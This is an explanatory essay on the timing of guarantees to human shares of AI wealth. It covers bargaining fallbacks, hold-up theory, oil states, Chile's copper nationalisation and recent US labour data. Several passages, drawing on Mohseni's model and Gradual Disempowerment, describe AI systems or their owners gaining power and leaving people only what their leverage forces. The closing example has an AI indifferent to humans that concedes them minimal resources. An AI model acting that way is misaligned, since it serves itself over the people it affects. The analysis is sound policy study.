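# When to secure human claims on AI wealth: the risk of fixing the rules too early and the risk of waiting too long

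## What would be agreed, between whom, and why does the timing matter?

Most people live on wages or on money that comes from somebody's wages, such as a partner's pay, a pension, or a benefit funded partly by taxes on work. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots took over most of the work people are now paid to do, output might grow enormously while wages fell, and the income would go to whoever owned the machines. Economists, philosophers and AI companies have therefore proposed guarantees, meaning rules that would give people part of the new wealth whether or not any employer still wanted to hire them. The timing of these guarantees matters as well as the amount. People could press for binding terms soon, while firms and governments still depend on their work, or wait until the new economy has taken shape and they know what there is to divide.

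### What people might claim

An entitlement is a claim to income, goods, assets or a say in decisions that its holder keeps without having to work for it. The vote is an entitlement, and so is child benefit in countries that pay it to every family. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists several forms that claims on wealth from AI could take. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any work a person can, which for Trammell and Ho includes physical work by robots.) Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Universal basic services would give everyone free access to what they need, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not supply to all. Under universal basic capital, citizens own assets themselves, such as shares in an index fund or in AI firms, and live on the dividends, perhaps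 with limits on selling the assets. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets on the public's behalf. Alaska's fund pays dividends, while Norway's helps to finance public services.

Trammell and Ho think the main difference between these schemes is how much control people get over the machines and companies that produce the income. Citizens who receive cash payments can influence the firms only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A state that holds shares can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects its dividends wherever the company moves. Citizens who hold the shares themselves can do both without the state. Trammell and Ho also describe a deliberately extreme scheme, which they admit sounds cartoonish, in which each citizen owns a piece of valuable equipment and a switch that can shut it down. It shows that some entitlements, unlike a monthly cheque,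 let their holders withhold something, as workers do when they strike.

Any of these could also be a legal right, which a citizen could enforce in court against a government that wanted to stop paying. As of late 2026, no government appears to have enacted a binding general guarantee of this kind. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists a bill, company proposals and White House discussions about public stakes in AI firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a newly elected Congress whose plans for AI are still unclear. Voluntary pledges do exist, such as the one reported in Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026).

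### Who the parties are

"Agreement" here covers statutes, constitutional clauses, treaties and contracts, as well as settlements that nobody ever signed, such as the expectation that a government which taxes people will also listen to them. The parties need not negotiate formally. In Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic paper, bargaining theory applies if three conditions hold: the parties can want different things, each can affect the other's outcomes, and the way they divide resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

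Most proposals involve an agreement between citizens and workers on one side and the owners of AI firms on the other, with governments somewhere between them. A government can act for its citizens by taxing the firms, but it can also be a party that citizens need an agreement with. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, point out that democratic governments answer to citizens partly because they depend on what citizens produce. A state that drew its revenue from a few automated companies and handed some of it out would have less reason to listen to the people it was paying. Huang and Manning also worry that poorer countries, which may have no AI industry to tax, could become permanently dependent on countries that do.

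The agreement could also be between states. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a deal in which the United States and China divide future resources before either knows who will come out ahead.

In another literature, the two sides are humans and AI systems that act for themselves. Mohseni uses the "preferences" of AI systems to summarize what they reliably do, without claiming that they have feelings or inner wishes. The analysis also applies if AI remains a tool. In that case, Mohseni writes, the other party is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else.

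### Leverage and fallbacks

Leverage is what a party can withhold from the other side, or the harm it can inflict, if they reach no agreement. Ordinary people's most familiar leverage comes from their work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the concern that the populations of developed economies would lose "the leverage they enjoyed from being essential to wealth creation". But being essential is not enough. Enslaved people in the American South were essential to the cotton economy and got next to nothing from it, because their owners used force to stop them from withholding their labour.

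In Mohseni's model, humans can have both kinds of leverage, because they can supply something the AI needs or do damage if talks fail. The model also shows that people gain little from being needed if they undercut each other. When a buyer can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Workers form unions partly to avoid this.

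Each side's disagreement point, or fallback, is what it ends up with if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If they are dividing something like money, and each values every extra unit equally, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left.

Suppose workers and owners have 100 to divide if they reach a deal. Without one, workers could get by on 30 from savings and small-scale work for each other, and owners could make 20 on their own. The deal therefore adds 50. If the two sides split that gain equally, workers end up with 55 and owners with 45. Now suppose machines let the owners make 70 on their own, while the workers' fallback drops to 5 because the firms have bought up the land and energy the workers would have lived on. Both sides still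 gain from a deal, but it adds only 25, so the workers' share falls to 17.5.

| Situation | Pie | Workers' fallback | Owners' fallback | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need the workers | 100 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Owners need them much less | 100 | 5 | 70 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Economy ten times as large, workers barely needed | 1,000 | 5 | 950 | 27.5 | 972.5 |

In the last row, the economy has grown tenfold and the workers are worse off than at the start, although nobody has cheated and both sides prefer the deal to no deal. Mohseni makes the same point by separating the disagreement point, which is what people get without a deal, from the baseline, which is how well humans lived before AI. Bargaining guarantees people only the disagreement point, so if that can fall below the baseline, a peaceful and efficient agreement can leave them poorer than they were.

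An equal split of the gains is a generous assumption for the workers, because a side that can wait longer or act faster may take more than half. If the owners in the first row took four fifths of the 50 in gains, the workers would get 40 instead of 55.

The main question is whether people's fallback, meaning what they would have if talks failed, would really get worse. Mohseni grants that it would not if an AI or its owner could get everything it wanted without touching what people already have. But people could become worse off even without a war, if somebody richer outbid them for land, energy and materials.

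### Two ways to get the timing wrong

Going by the table, the workers should sign a deal in the first row, while the owners still need them. If they secured 55 per cent of output and the promise held, they would have 55 in the second row and 550 in the third. But in the second row the owners would get 45 by keeping the deal and 70 by breaking it. So an early agreement protects people only if it comes with lock-in, which means fixing a rule so that it is very hard to change later. Constitutional clauses with high bars for amendment are an example.

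The AI may have reason to agree to terms with humans before it becomes the stronger side. In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the transition to more independent AI during an early period, and they will do so if they expect the transition to leave them worse off. A halt may deprive both sides of a better future, so the AI can also benefit from a credible promise about later terms. If the promise is made after humans have lost the power to halt the transition, its terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

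The other reason is that nobody may know which side will be stronger. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take nearly everything. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser falls to 1. Suppose both countries care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the midpoint between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should sign. Once one country knows it will win, it no longer has this reason to sign.

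Signing early can still go badly. Suppose a parliament amends the constitution in 2027 to pay every adult 1,500 a month, not adjusted for inflation, from a levy on the profits of companies that "develop and sell AI models". In return for their support, it promises those companies that they will never face any other special tax. By 2040 selling models earns almost nothing, because good ones are free. The profits now go to the owners of robot fleets, power stations and land, which the levy doesn't cover. Rents have tripled, and the 1,500 the state still pays is no longer enough to live on. The old AI companies own many of the robots and have enough allies in parliament to block any amendment.

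Forethought's central worry about early deals is that people may make enormous commitments before they understand them. Societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts for the same reason. A bad deal would also be harder to repair than most mistakes today, because someone who has signed away a claim and can no longer sell their labour has no obvious way to earn the wealth back.

Suppose a second country decides to wait. Commissions study the question through the 2030s, and each reports that the evidence is still coming in. In 2040, with most people out of work, the unions call a general strike for a permanent public share of automated output, but the strike doesn't stop the lorries or the data centres. The treasury used to rely on taxes on wages and now relies on payments from six companies. When the finance minister asks the companies for a third of their profits, they offer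 a voluntary fund worth 2 per cent, which they will review every year. The unions accept because their members can't get anything better by refusing. Huang and Manning expect something like this if governments leave redistribution until later, because by the time people need it, the owners may be able to escape taxation and citizens may be too weak to demand a share.

This might not be very bad in material terms. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before giving 1 per cent of it to people abroad would provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. On this view, the waiting country's citizens could be comfortable and still have lost their say over how their society runs, as well as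 any assurance that the money will keep coming.

Even that loss is uncertain. Trammell and Ho observe that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Taxpayers sustain these transfers by supporting a legal order that punishes anyone who cheats, and this need not end when most people stop working. Trammell and Ho still understand why people might hope for a stronger guarantee than an understanding among the wealthy. By the same logic, they write, robot owners could support everyone else without any policy if each cooperated only with owners who made their annual gifts. A shock or a renegotiation could upset that arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The urgency of an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether today's transfers rest on the bargaining power of those who receive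 them or on habits and rules among those who pay. Someone who believes the second has much less reason to hurry.

### Early in some parts, late in others

The two countries in these scenarios each made a single decision, but neither had to decide everything at once. An agreement about AI wealth settles who holds a claim, how large it is, what unit measures it, when payment starts, and who may change the terms. These terms can be set at different times. A parliament could decide in 2027 that every resident holds an equal claim that nobody can sell, and leave the size of the claim and the tax base to a vote in 2035, when it will know where the profits are.

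Forethought suggests several ways to limit the damage from a bad early deal. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could agree in advance to void a deal if a later, better-informed judge finds that it was misconceived when they made it. Or the deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again towards the end of that period, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for review after 30 years.

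However, the parties will settle any terms they leave open using the leverage they have at the later date. In the example above, the parliament that fixes the claim in 2027 and the amount in 2035 has protected people against losing the claim, but not against the claim being worth very little.

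## Why might human leverage fall, and is it falling yet?

Leaving some terms open is dangerous only if people will have less leverage when they return to settle them. Writers who expect this start by asking why governments and companies look after ordinary people at all today.

### What people's work buys them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep governments and markets on their side in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do so without intending to, because governments and companies depend on them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and a company needs staff and customers with money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more for citizens than elections do, and that people underrate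 it because no society has ever been without it.

States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to teach children to read, and the same needs pushed governments towards giving more people the vote. Dictatorships also depend on people. They need staff for the secret police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies have an incentive to look after people who bring in taxes or profits and people who could threaten their hold on power. Technology firms in California, for example, offered free laundry and meals cooked by star chefs because a good engineer could leave for a rival. Drago and Laine also credit the ideas of the Enlightenment and greater wealth, since a medieval king who wanted to help the poor couldn't have paid for much help. AI would add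 to the wealth, and its effect on people's ideals is hard to guess, but Drago and Laine think it would remove the incentives.

Human leverage would start to fall in firms. Once an AI system does a job better for less money, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that an employer can copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a skilled person takes years to train, and that employers pay social security contributions on people but not on software. Firms and students who see this coming also stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which speeds up the switch to AI.

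As wages shrink, ordinary people spend less. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, so firms largely produce what consumers will pay for. If income moves to the owners of AI, firms will produce what those owners want instead. Governments would come to rely on taxes on AI profits, so a better-educated population would no longer bring in much extra revenue. With automated surveillance and weapons, they would also need fewer police and soldiers, who might disobey. Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, a parliament could try to protect workers by law, but the firms that gain from replacing them would have more and more money to lobby against it.

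People could lose influence this way and stay comfortable. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy booms, citizens receive payments and elections continue, but the elections have less and less effect on how the country is run. In the harsher one, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The weak point in the argument is the link between being needed and being treated well. Enslaved cotton workers were needed and got almost nothing, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. The argument relies on a different claim, that governments neglect people they don't need. Oil-rich countries offer a test of this claim because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much.

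### Governments that live off oil

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government is funded mainly by rents, or income from owning a resource. Many of these countries have grown more slowly and have poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine named their intelligence curse after it.

One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth over $24 trillion and where an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It isn't a strong example, because those minerals are still in the ground and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, blames war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

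They also report a better comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, very poor in the 1970s, and earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation for such differences is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy their people off with welfare.

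This supports the broad claim that leverage matters, since the rulers who feared their people treated them better. It doesn't support the narrower claim that the leverage has to come from work, because Omanis got schools and clinics even though the government had little need for their taxes. Drago and Laine find little reassurance in this, because a ruler who has bought off his people can go back to repression, and a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might not have to fear a revolt.

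Researchers disagree more about whether oil harms democracy. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. It is hard to tell from comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark how much of the difference is due to oil, because Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided this problem in a 2011 article by following individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from the 1970s onwards, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began collecting far more of the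 revenue. The average effect therefore seems to depend on the period and the method, which makes it a shaky basis for predicting the effects of AI revenue.

Norway is the best-known exception. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and the sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the Norwegian finance ministry, warns that other countries may struggle to copy this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had working courts, an active press and little corruption before it found oil.

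Norway is also a problem for the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose, which is where states get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied, on average, 11.5 per cent of revenue in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold if OECD budgets come to look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia (75 per cent from oil) or Congo (about a third from mining). But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, even though Norway is among the best places in the world to live and Congo is among the poorest. Where a government gets its revenue may indicate its temptations, but not whether it will give in to them.

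If outcomes depend mostly on the institutions that exist before the money arrives, that is a reason to act early on courts, elections and honest administration, but less of a reason to fix payments early. Norway struck oil in 1969 but did not pass the law creating its oil fund until 1990.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse stronger or weaker. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, and oil states still need people to drill, guard and govern. AI might remove both limits, so Drago and Laine expect a stronger curse. But the United States and some other countries likely to collect AI revenue were democracies before it came, a group Masi and Ricciuti found to be fairly safe.

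### Supporting people who don't work

Trammell and Ho describe the history behind the gloomy view, in which industry brought workers together in cities and employers wanted them literate, which made it easier to strike for the vote. But they suspect the view is too fatalistic, because rich countries already support elderly, disabled and destitute people, and they think this support could outlast those conditions.

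Individuals can hold an entitlement without any labour to withhold. Developed countries support people who have been severely disabled from birth, even if they have never worked and never will be able to. Pensions are weaker evidence for this, because pensioners vote in large numbers and most of them worked for decades on the understanding that they would be supported later. The workers who pay for pensions also expect to grow old, so a cut today threatens their own retirement.

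But the voters who back that support do have labour to withhold, and they are the majority. In a fully automated economy, a small number of owners would be paying to support nearly everyone else, which no country has tried. To the extent that today's transfers depend on the votes of working people, they will last only as long as those votes decide what the government does.

Another reply is that people will still be needed. Suppose producing something takes a hundred tasks and machines do ninety-nine of them almost for free. The last task then limits output, and firms will bid up the pay of anyone who can do it. In modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine reproduce, wages depend heavily on whether such tasks remain. When machines gradually take over every task, wages eventually collapse. In another scenario, the share of tasks that only people can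 do drops sharply and then stops falling, and wages plunge but later recover.

Some of those tasks might survive because customers want a person to do them. Most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine reply that this preference isn't enough to keep teachers employed, because a government that no longer profits from educated citizens has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't make up the difference. Their reply is strongest if most people have already lost their income, because if enough human jobs survive, parents will still have wages to pay for teachers.

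### What the labour market shows so far

The best measure of workers' leverage would be how much owners could still produce if workers stayed at home. No official statistic records that, so the available figures are only proxies, some better than others.

The most quoted measure is the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 per cent in American non-farm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, puts it at 65 per cent in the early 1950s. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay still rose 1.0 per cent after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1 per cent.

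The latest figure is preliminary, and revisions can be as large as the quarterly changes. The Indeed Hiring Lab put the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1 per cent, while Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026), written after the next quarter's release, put it at 53.7. The series covers about three quarters of the economy, leaving out government, non-profit organisations and households. Kulveit and colleagues cite a broader measure that has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the size of the decline depends on the measure.

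AI can't have caused most of the fall in labor's share of income, which has been going on for decades. Daily Sabah attributes the fall to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, with AI as a possible recent addition. Union members made up about a fifth of American employees in the early 1980s and make up about a tenth today. Workers did lose leverage over this period, but largely to cheaper workers abroad.

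The labour share measures how much of the country's income goes to workers, which is different from how much output they could withhold. It can fall because a few very profitable firms grow large, even if those firms would close without their staff. If every American worker stayed at home tomorrow, the country would lose far more than 53 per cent of its output.

Data on young workers come closer to showing whom employers can do without. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, to compare jobs that are highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment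 falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) splits this gap into a fall of about 11 per cent in the most exposed 40 per cent of jobs and a rise of 10 per cent in the rest. Part of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, and young people as a group have not lost a fifth of their jobs.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, without dismissing more of them or cutting their base pay. Drago and Laine had predicted in April 2025 that companies would stop recruiting entry-level workers long before they dismissed anyone. But cautious employers also cut hiring first in a slow economy, so the pattern alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

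According to Fortune (2026), critics' main alternative explanations are higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and the spread of remote work. In the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. Employment losses are concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown the cause.

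Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on total unemployment has been slight. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites further studies that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. A real effect on hiring in some occupations now seems more likely than not, though AI's part in it is uncertain.

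Employers have become less eager to hire some people entering office work, so those people have less leverage from withholding their labor. We can infer little from this about the leverage of people already in those offices.

People who have jobs can at least threaten to leave them. In September 2026, 3.4 million American workers quit, while employers laid off 1.6 million and had 7.52 million vacancies, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quits are probably the closest measure of leverage among the regular statistics, since few people resign without somewhere to go. But they measure workers' leverage over a single employer, which depends on other employers wanting to hire them, and they also rise and fall with the business cycle.

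Collective leverage is harder to measure. How long firms can keep operating during a strike, and whether that time is getting longer, would be a better indicator than the number of strikes or the share of firms that have adopted AI. A year with few strikes can mean that workers are too weak to strike or that employers give in to the threat of one. Adoption surveys are no better, because a bank where every clerk uses a chatbot still stops if the clerks walk out.

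### How long the window might stay open

Trammell and Ho expect that the politically feasible options for sharing AI wealth may begin to shrink at some point, but they give no date. Drago and Laine think AGI could arrive within a few years but expect robots to lag behind, so manual workers would be needed for longer than office workers. These are forecasts about technology, and there is no measurement of leverage to check them against.

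The trends don't show when human leverage might run out either. The gap for young workers was 13 per cent in 2025 and has widened by roughly half a percentage point a month, as Fortune reported in July. At that pace, the time left to secure claims looks short. But the American labour share has lost about 12 points in some 75 years, and at that pace it would take more than three centuries to reach zero. Neither trend can be extended with any confidence, because in models like Korinek and Suh's, wages can hold up for a long time and then drop quickly.

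Different kinds of leverage would also run out at different times. Office workers could lose theirs while electricians and nurses kept theirs, and soldiers would keep the power to refuse an order to shoot for as long as governments needed them. So far, the people with the least leverage are those who haven't yet been hired. Experienced workers could still stop the economy by refusing to work, but they see little in their own jobs to alarm them. Employers have so far adjusted by hiring less and leaving pay alone, so wages may be among the last things to reflect a loss of leverage.

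## What happens to an agreement when one side's leverage falls after signing?

An agreement that people sign while they are still needed has to hold later, when they may no longer be needed. By then the owners of AI would already have much of what they wanted from the deal and might lose little by breaking it. Economists have studied this problem in contracts between firms since the 1970s, and political scientists have studied it in deals between mining companies and governments.

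### Hold-up between two firms

Hold-up means reopening a deal to take more once the other side has made investments or concessions it cannot reverse. The economist Oliver Williamson traced the danger to investments worth far more inside one relationship than outside it. In 1978 Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian suggested measuring the danger by the difference between what an asset earns from its present customer and what the next-best customer would pay. The present customer can try to take that difference.

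Suppose a carmaker wants door panels that are worth 100 to it. A supplier would have to spend 60 on presses that fit only this car and 20 on running them, so the project creates a surplus of 20. They agree on a price of 90, which leaves the supplier a profit of 10. Once the presses are built, the supplier could sell them for scrap at 5. The carmaker then cuts its offer to 30. The supplier accepts because 30 covers the running costs and leaves 10, which is better than 5, even though it loses 50 on the project as a whole.

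A gentler carmaker might reopen the talks and split the remaining gain equally, as in Nash's solution. The price would then be 62.5, leaving the supplier 42.5 to cover the 60 it spent, so it would still lose 17.5. A supplier that expects this won't build the presses, and both firms miss out on a worthwhile project.

A court could hold the carmaker to the price of 90, but contracts never cover everything, and the carmaker might find fault with the quality or the delivery dates. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract leaves a decision about an asset unsettled, the owner makes it, so ownership changes what each side can fall back on. If the carmaker buys the presses itself, the supplier has no investment in them to lose. In 1990 Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many people and many assets. A worker who has learned to use one particular machine, for example,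 is vulnerable to whoever can keep her away from it. But using ownership to protect one side leaves the other exposed, so the other side invests less.

Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's best-known example was Fisher Body's alleged hold-up of General Motors, which bought the supplier in 1926. Ronald Coase later examined the records and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. Firms that hope to do business with each other again also have a reason not to hold each other up.

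### Mining companies and their hosts

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described a similar problem between companies and governments, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a mining company digs, it can still go to another country, and the government lacks the money and skills to dig for itself. The government therefore offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it. Local people learn to run it, and if it turns out to be very profitable, the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or takes the mine.

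Chile's copper industry followed this path. Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, owned its three largest mines. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) describes a 1955 law that replaced a flat 65 per cent tax on profits with a rate that started at 75 per cent and fell to 50 per cent for companies that doubled their output. Anaconda expanded, but Kennecott told the Chilean Congress that it planned no large new investments, which made it unpopular. The head of its Chilean business came to think that nationalisation was inevitable.

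In 1964 Eduardo Frei won Chile's presidency after promising that the state would buy 51 per cent of the copper mines. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering to sell, on terms meant to make a later seizure expensive. The fullest account is an unsigned blog post, *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011). Kennecott lent the $80 million sale price back to the new joint company for an expansion, so it put in no new money. It insured the loan with the American government for more than the previous book value of its whole Chilean business, and the Chilean state guaranteed the loan under New York law. An American state bank lent another $110 million. Kennecott also sold copper years in advance to European and Asian customers, and sold the right to collect their payments to Italian-led and Japanese-led groups of lenders for $45 million.

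Kennecott's Robert Haldeman said the aim was that "nobody expropriates Kennecott without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents". *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations* (Fleming, 1973) confirms the sale price and the state guarantee.

Salvador Allende won the 1970 election on a promise to nationalise copper completely. His lawyers chose a constitutional amendment over an ordinary law because an amendment would annul the earlier contracts, and Congress passed it unanimously in July 1971. Chile offered the companies the book value of their mines minus "excessive profits", defined as anything above 12 per cent a year since 1955. By this formula Kennecott's mine owed Chile $310 million. According to Kennecott's lawyers, the excessive profits came to $410 million, although the company had received only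 $253 million from the mine over the whole period.

Kennecott's precautions did not stop the seizure. Theodore Moran, a political scientist who studied them at the time, gives a reason in the notes to *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973). While Kennecott was arranging its alliances, most observers in Santiago expected the next president to be another moderate, who might yield to a little extra foreign pressure. Kennecott's customers also had little reason to fight for it, because Chile's mines produced 13 per cent more copper in 1971 than in the companies' best year and kept selling it at the world price.

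The precautions did help Kennecott get money out. The American government refused to reschedule Chile's debts until the companies' claims were settled, according to *Chile*, a compilation of articles on the Allende years, and in February 1972 Chile said it would pay Kennecott $84 million. Moran estimated that Kennecott, whose Chilean business had a net worth of $69 million in 1964, received about $115 million in profits and at least $93 million in compensation.

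Eden and colleagues, citing Moran, write that Anaconda, which had built no such alliances, got nothing. But in 1973, after Moran's article appeared, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende. His government wanted good relations with the United States and, Edwards reports, settled with both companies in 1974.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in Chile, 1945–65 | $53 million | $347 million |
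| Chile's share of company earnings, mid-1960s | 13% | 67% |
| Claimed | $276 million | $325 million |
| Received in the 1974 settlement | $68 million | $253 million |

Anaconda eventually recovered more than three quarters of its claim because of a coup, which no contract had provided for. Kennecott's arrangements still look shrewd because it had risked less and secured its money sooner, but they deserve less credit than the early accounts gave them.

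### When governments break their deals

Chile's case was not unusual for the industry. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments have seized foreign mines and oil operations more often than other foreign businesses, relative to the size of those industries.

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) covers oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. According to a summary on VoxEU, the same country was more likely to seize oil companies in periods when its institutions had weakened, so the result is not just due to some countries being more prone to seizures than others.

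Prices matter because a contract is most expensive to honour when there is most to share. An oil company may pay taxes on a field that loses money when prices are low because it expects to profit when they are high, but that is when the government is most tempted to take over the field. The AI equivalent of a high oil price would be a boom in automated output. A promise to give people a fixed percentage would cost the owners very little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it succeeded.

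Fear of hold-up also affects the terms parties ask for at the start. Edwards argues that some of the copper companies' high profits in Chile were compensation for the risk of losing the mines. On his formula, an investor who could earn 11.6 per cent safely and faced a one-in-ten chance of losing half the value of a foreign mine would need a return of about 17.5 per cent to invest in it. Chile later treated profits like these as excessive and deducted them.

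Vernon's model fits manufacturing much less well. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that foreign manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their bargaining power. Mexico's government had the most leverage over foreign carmakers before they arrived, when they wanted access to its market. The carmakers' position improved once they had built ties with local firms. Eden and colleagues explain that manufacturers could hold off new demands by continuing to bring in technology that the host country wanted and couldn't easily copy.

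*Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* warns that international investment agreements now also shield investors from renegotiation, so governments have to get the first contract right, including what happens if prices soar. The same protection that prevents hold-up locks in any mistakes in the contract.

### What people would be sinking

In Vernon's terms, people dealing with the owners of AI are in the mining company's position, and the owners are in the host government's. People contribute several things that are hard to take back.

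Workers show AI systems how to do their jobs by correcting their output or recording how they handle a case. They can stop, but the systems keep what they have already learned. The same is true of the writing, images and records that companies use to train models. Governments grant legal permission, for instance by letting companies build data centres, use copyrighted work or put software in charge of benefit decisions. They can formally withdraw it, but a tax office that has dismissed its clerks can't easily stop using the software that replaced them. Voters give political consent, for example to a police force that replaces officers with machines. If they change their minds, there may be no trained officers left to rehire.

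Many people with a claim on AI wealth never signed a deal that could be broken. A novelist whose books helped train a model, for example, was usually promised nothing in return. Hold-up theory applies best to bargains that people might still strike, such as a government speeding up permits now in exchange for a public share of profits in 2040.

The comparison with mining is limited because workers lack two advantages that Kennecott had. Kennecott's board could decide whether to invest, whereas no one decides for all workers, and each of them gains little by holding back data that others supply. Kennecott also had mines at home in the United States, while people whose wages disappear have no other economy in which to earn a living.

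Other differences favour people. In Chile, the government made the law and was also the party that grew stronger. Between people and AI companies, the law is made by a government that may still answer to voters. AI companies also spend enormous sums on data centres, which can't be moved any more than a copper mine can, so the government can raise taxes once they are built. This advantage may be short-lived, because the chips go out of date within a few years and the company can install the next ones elsewhere. Still, anyone who thinks governments will stay on their citizens' side has less reason to think that people are losing all their leverage.

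People's bargaining position may also be closer to a manufacturer's than a mining company's. As long as AI companies need fresh data, skilled staff or customers, people have something new to withhold each year, as the carmakers in Mexico did. Mohseni's model is meant to estimate how long that lasts.

### How much leverage is enough?

Mohseni asks when trade with AI will leave people better off than they were before it, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. The AI and humanity divide one unit of resources. The key quantity is the AI's independence, θ, which is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. If θ is 0.6, human cooperation adds the other 0.4. An AI that doesn't care about people will then give them at most 40 per cent of the resources, because it would do better alone than by giving them more.

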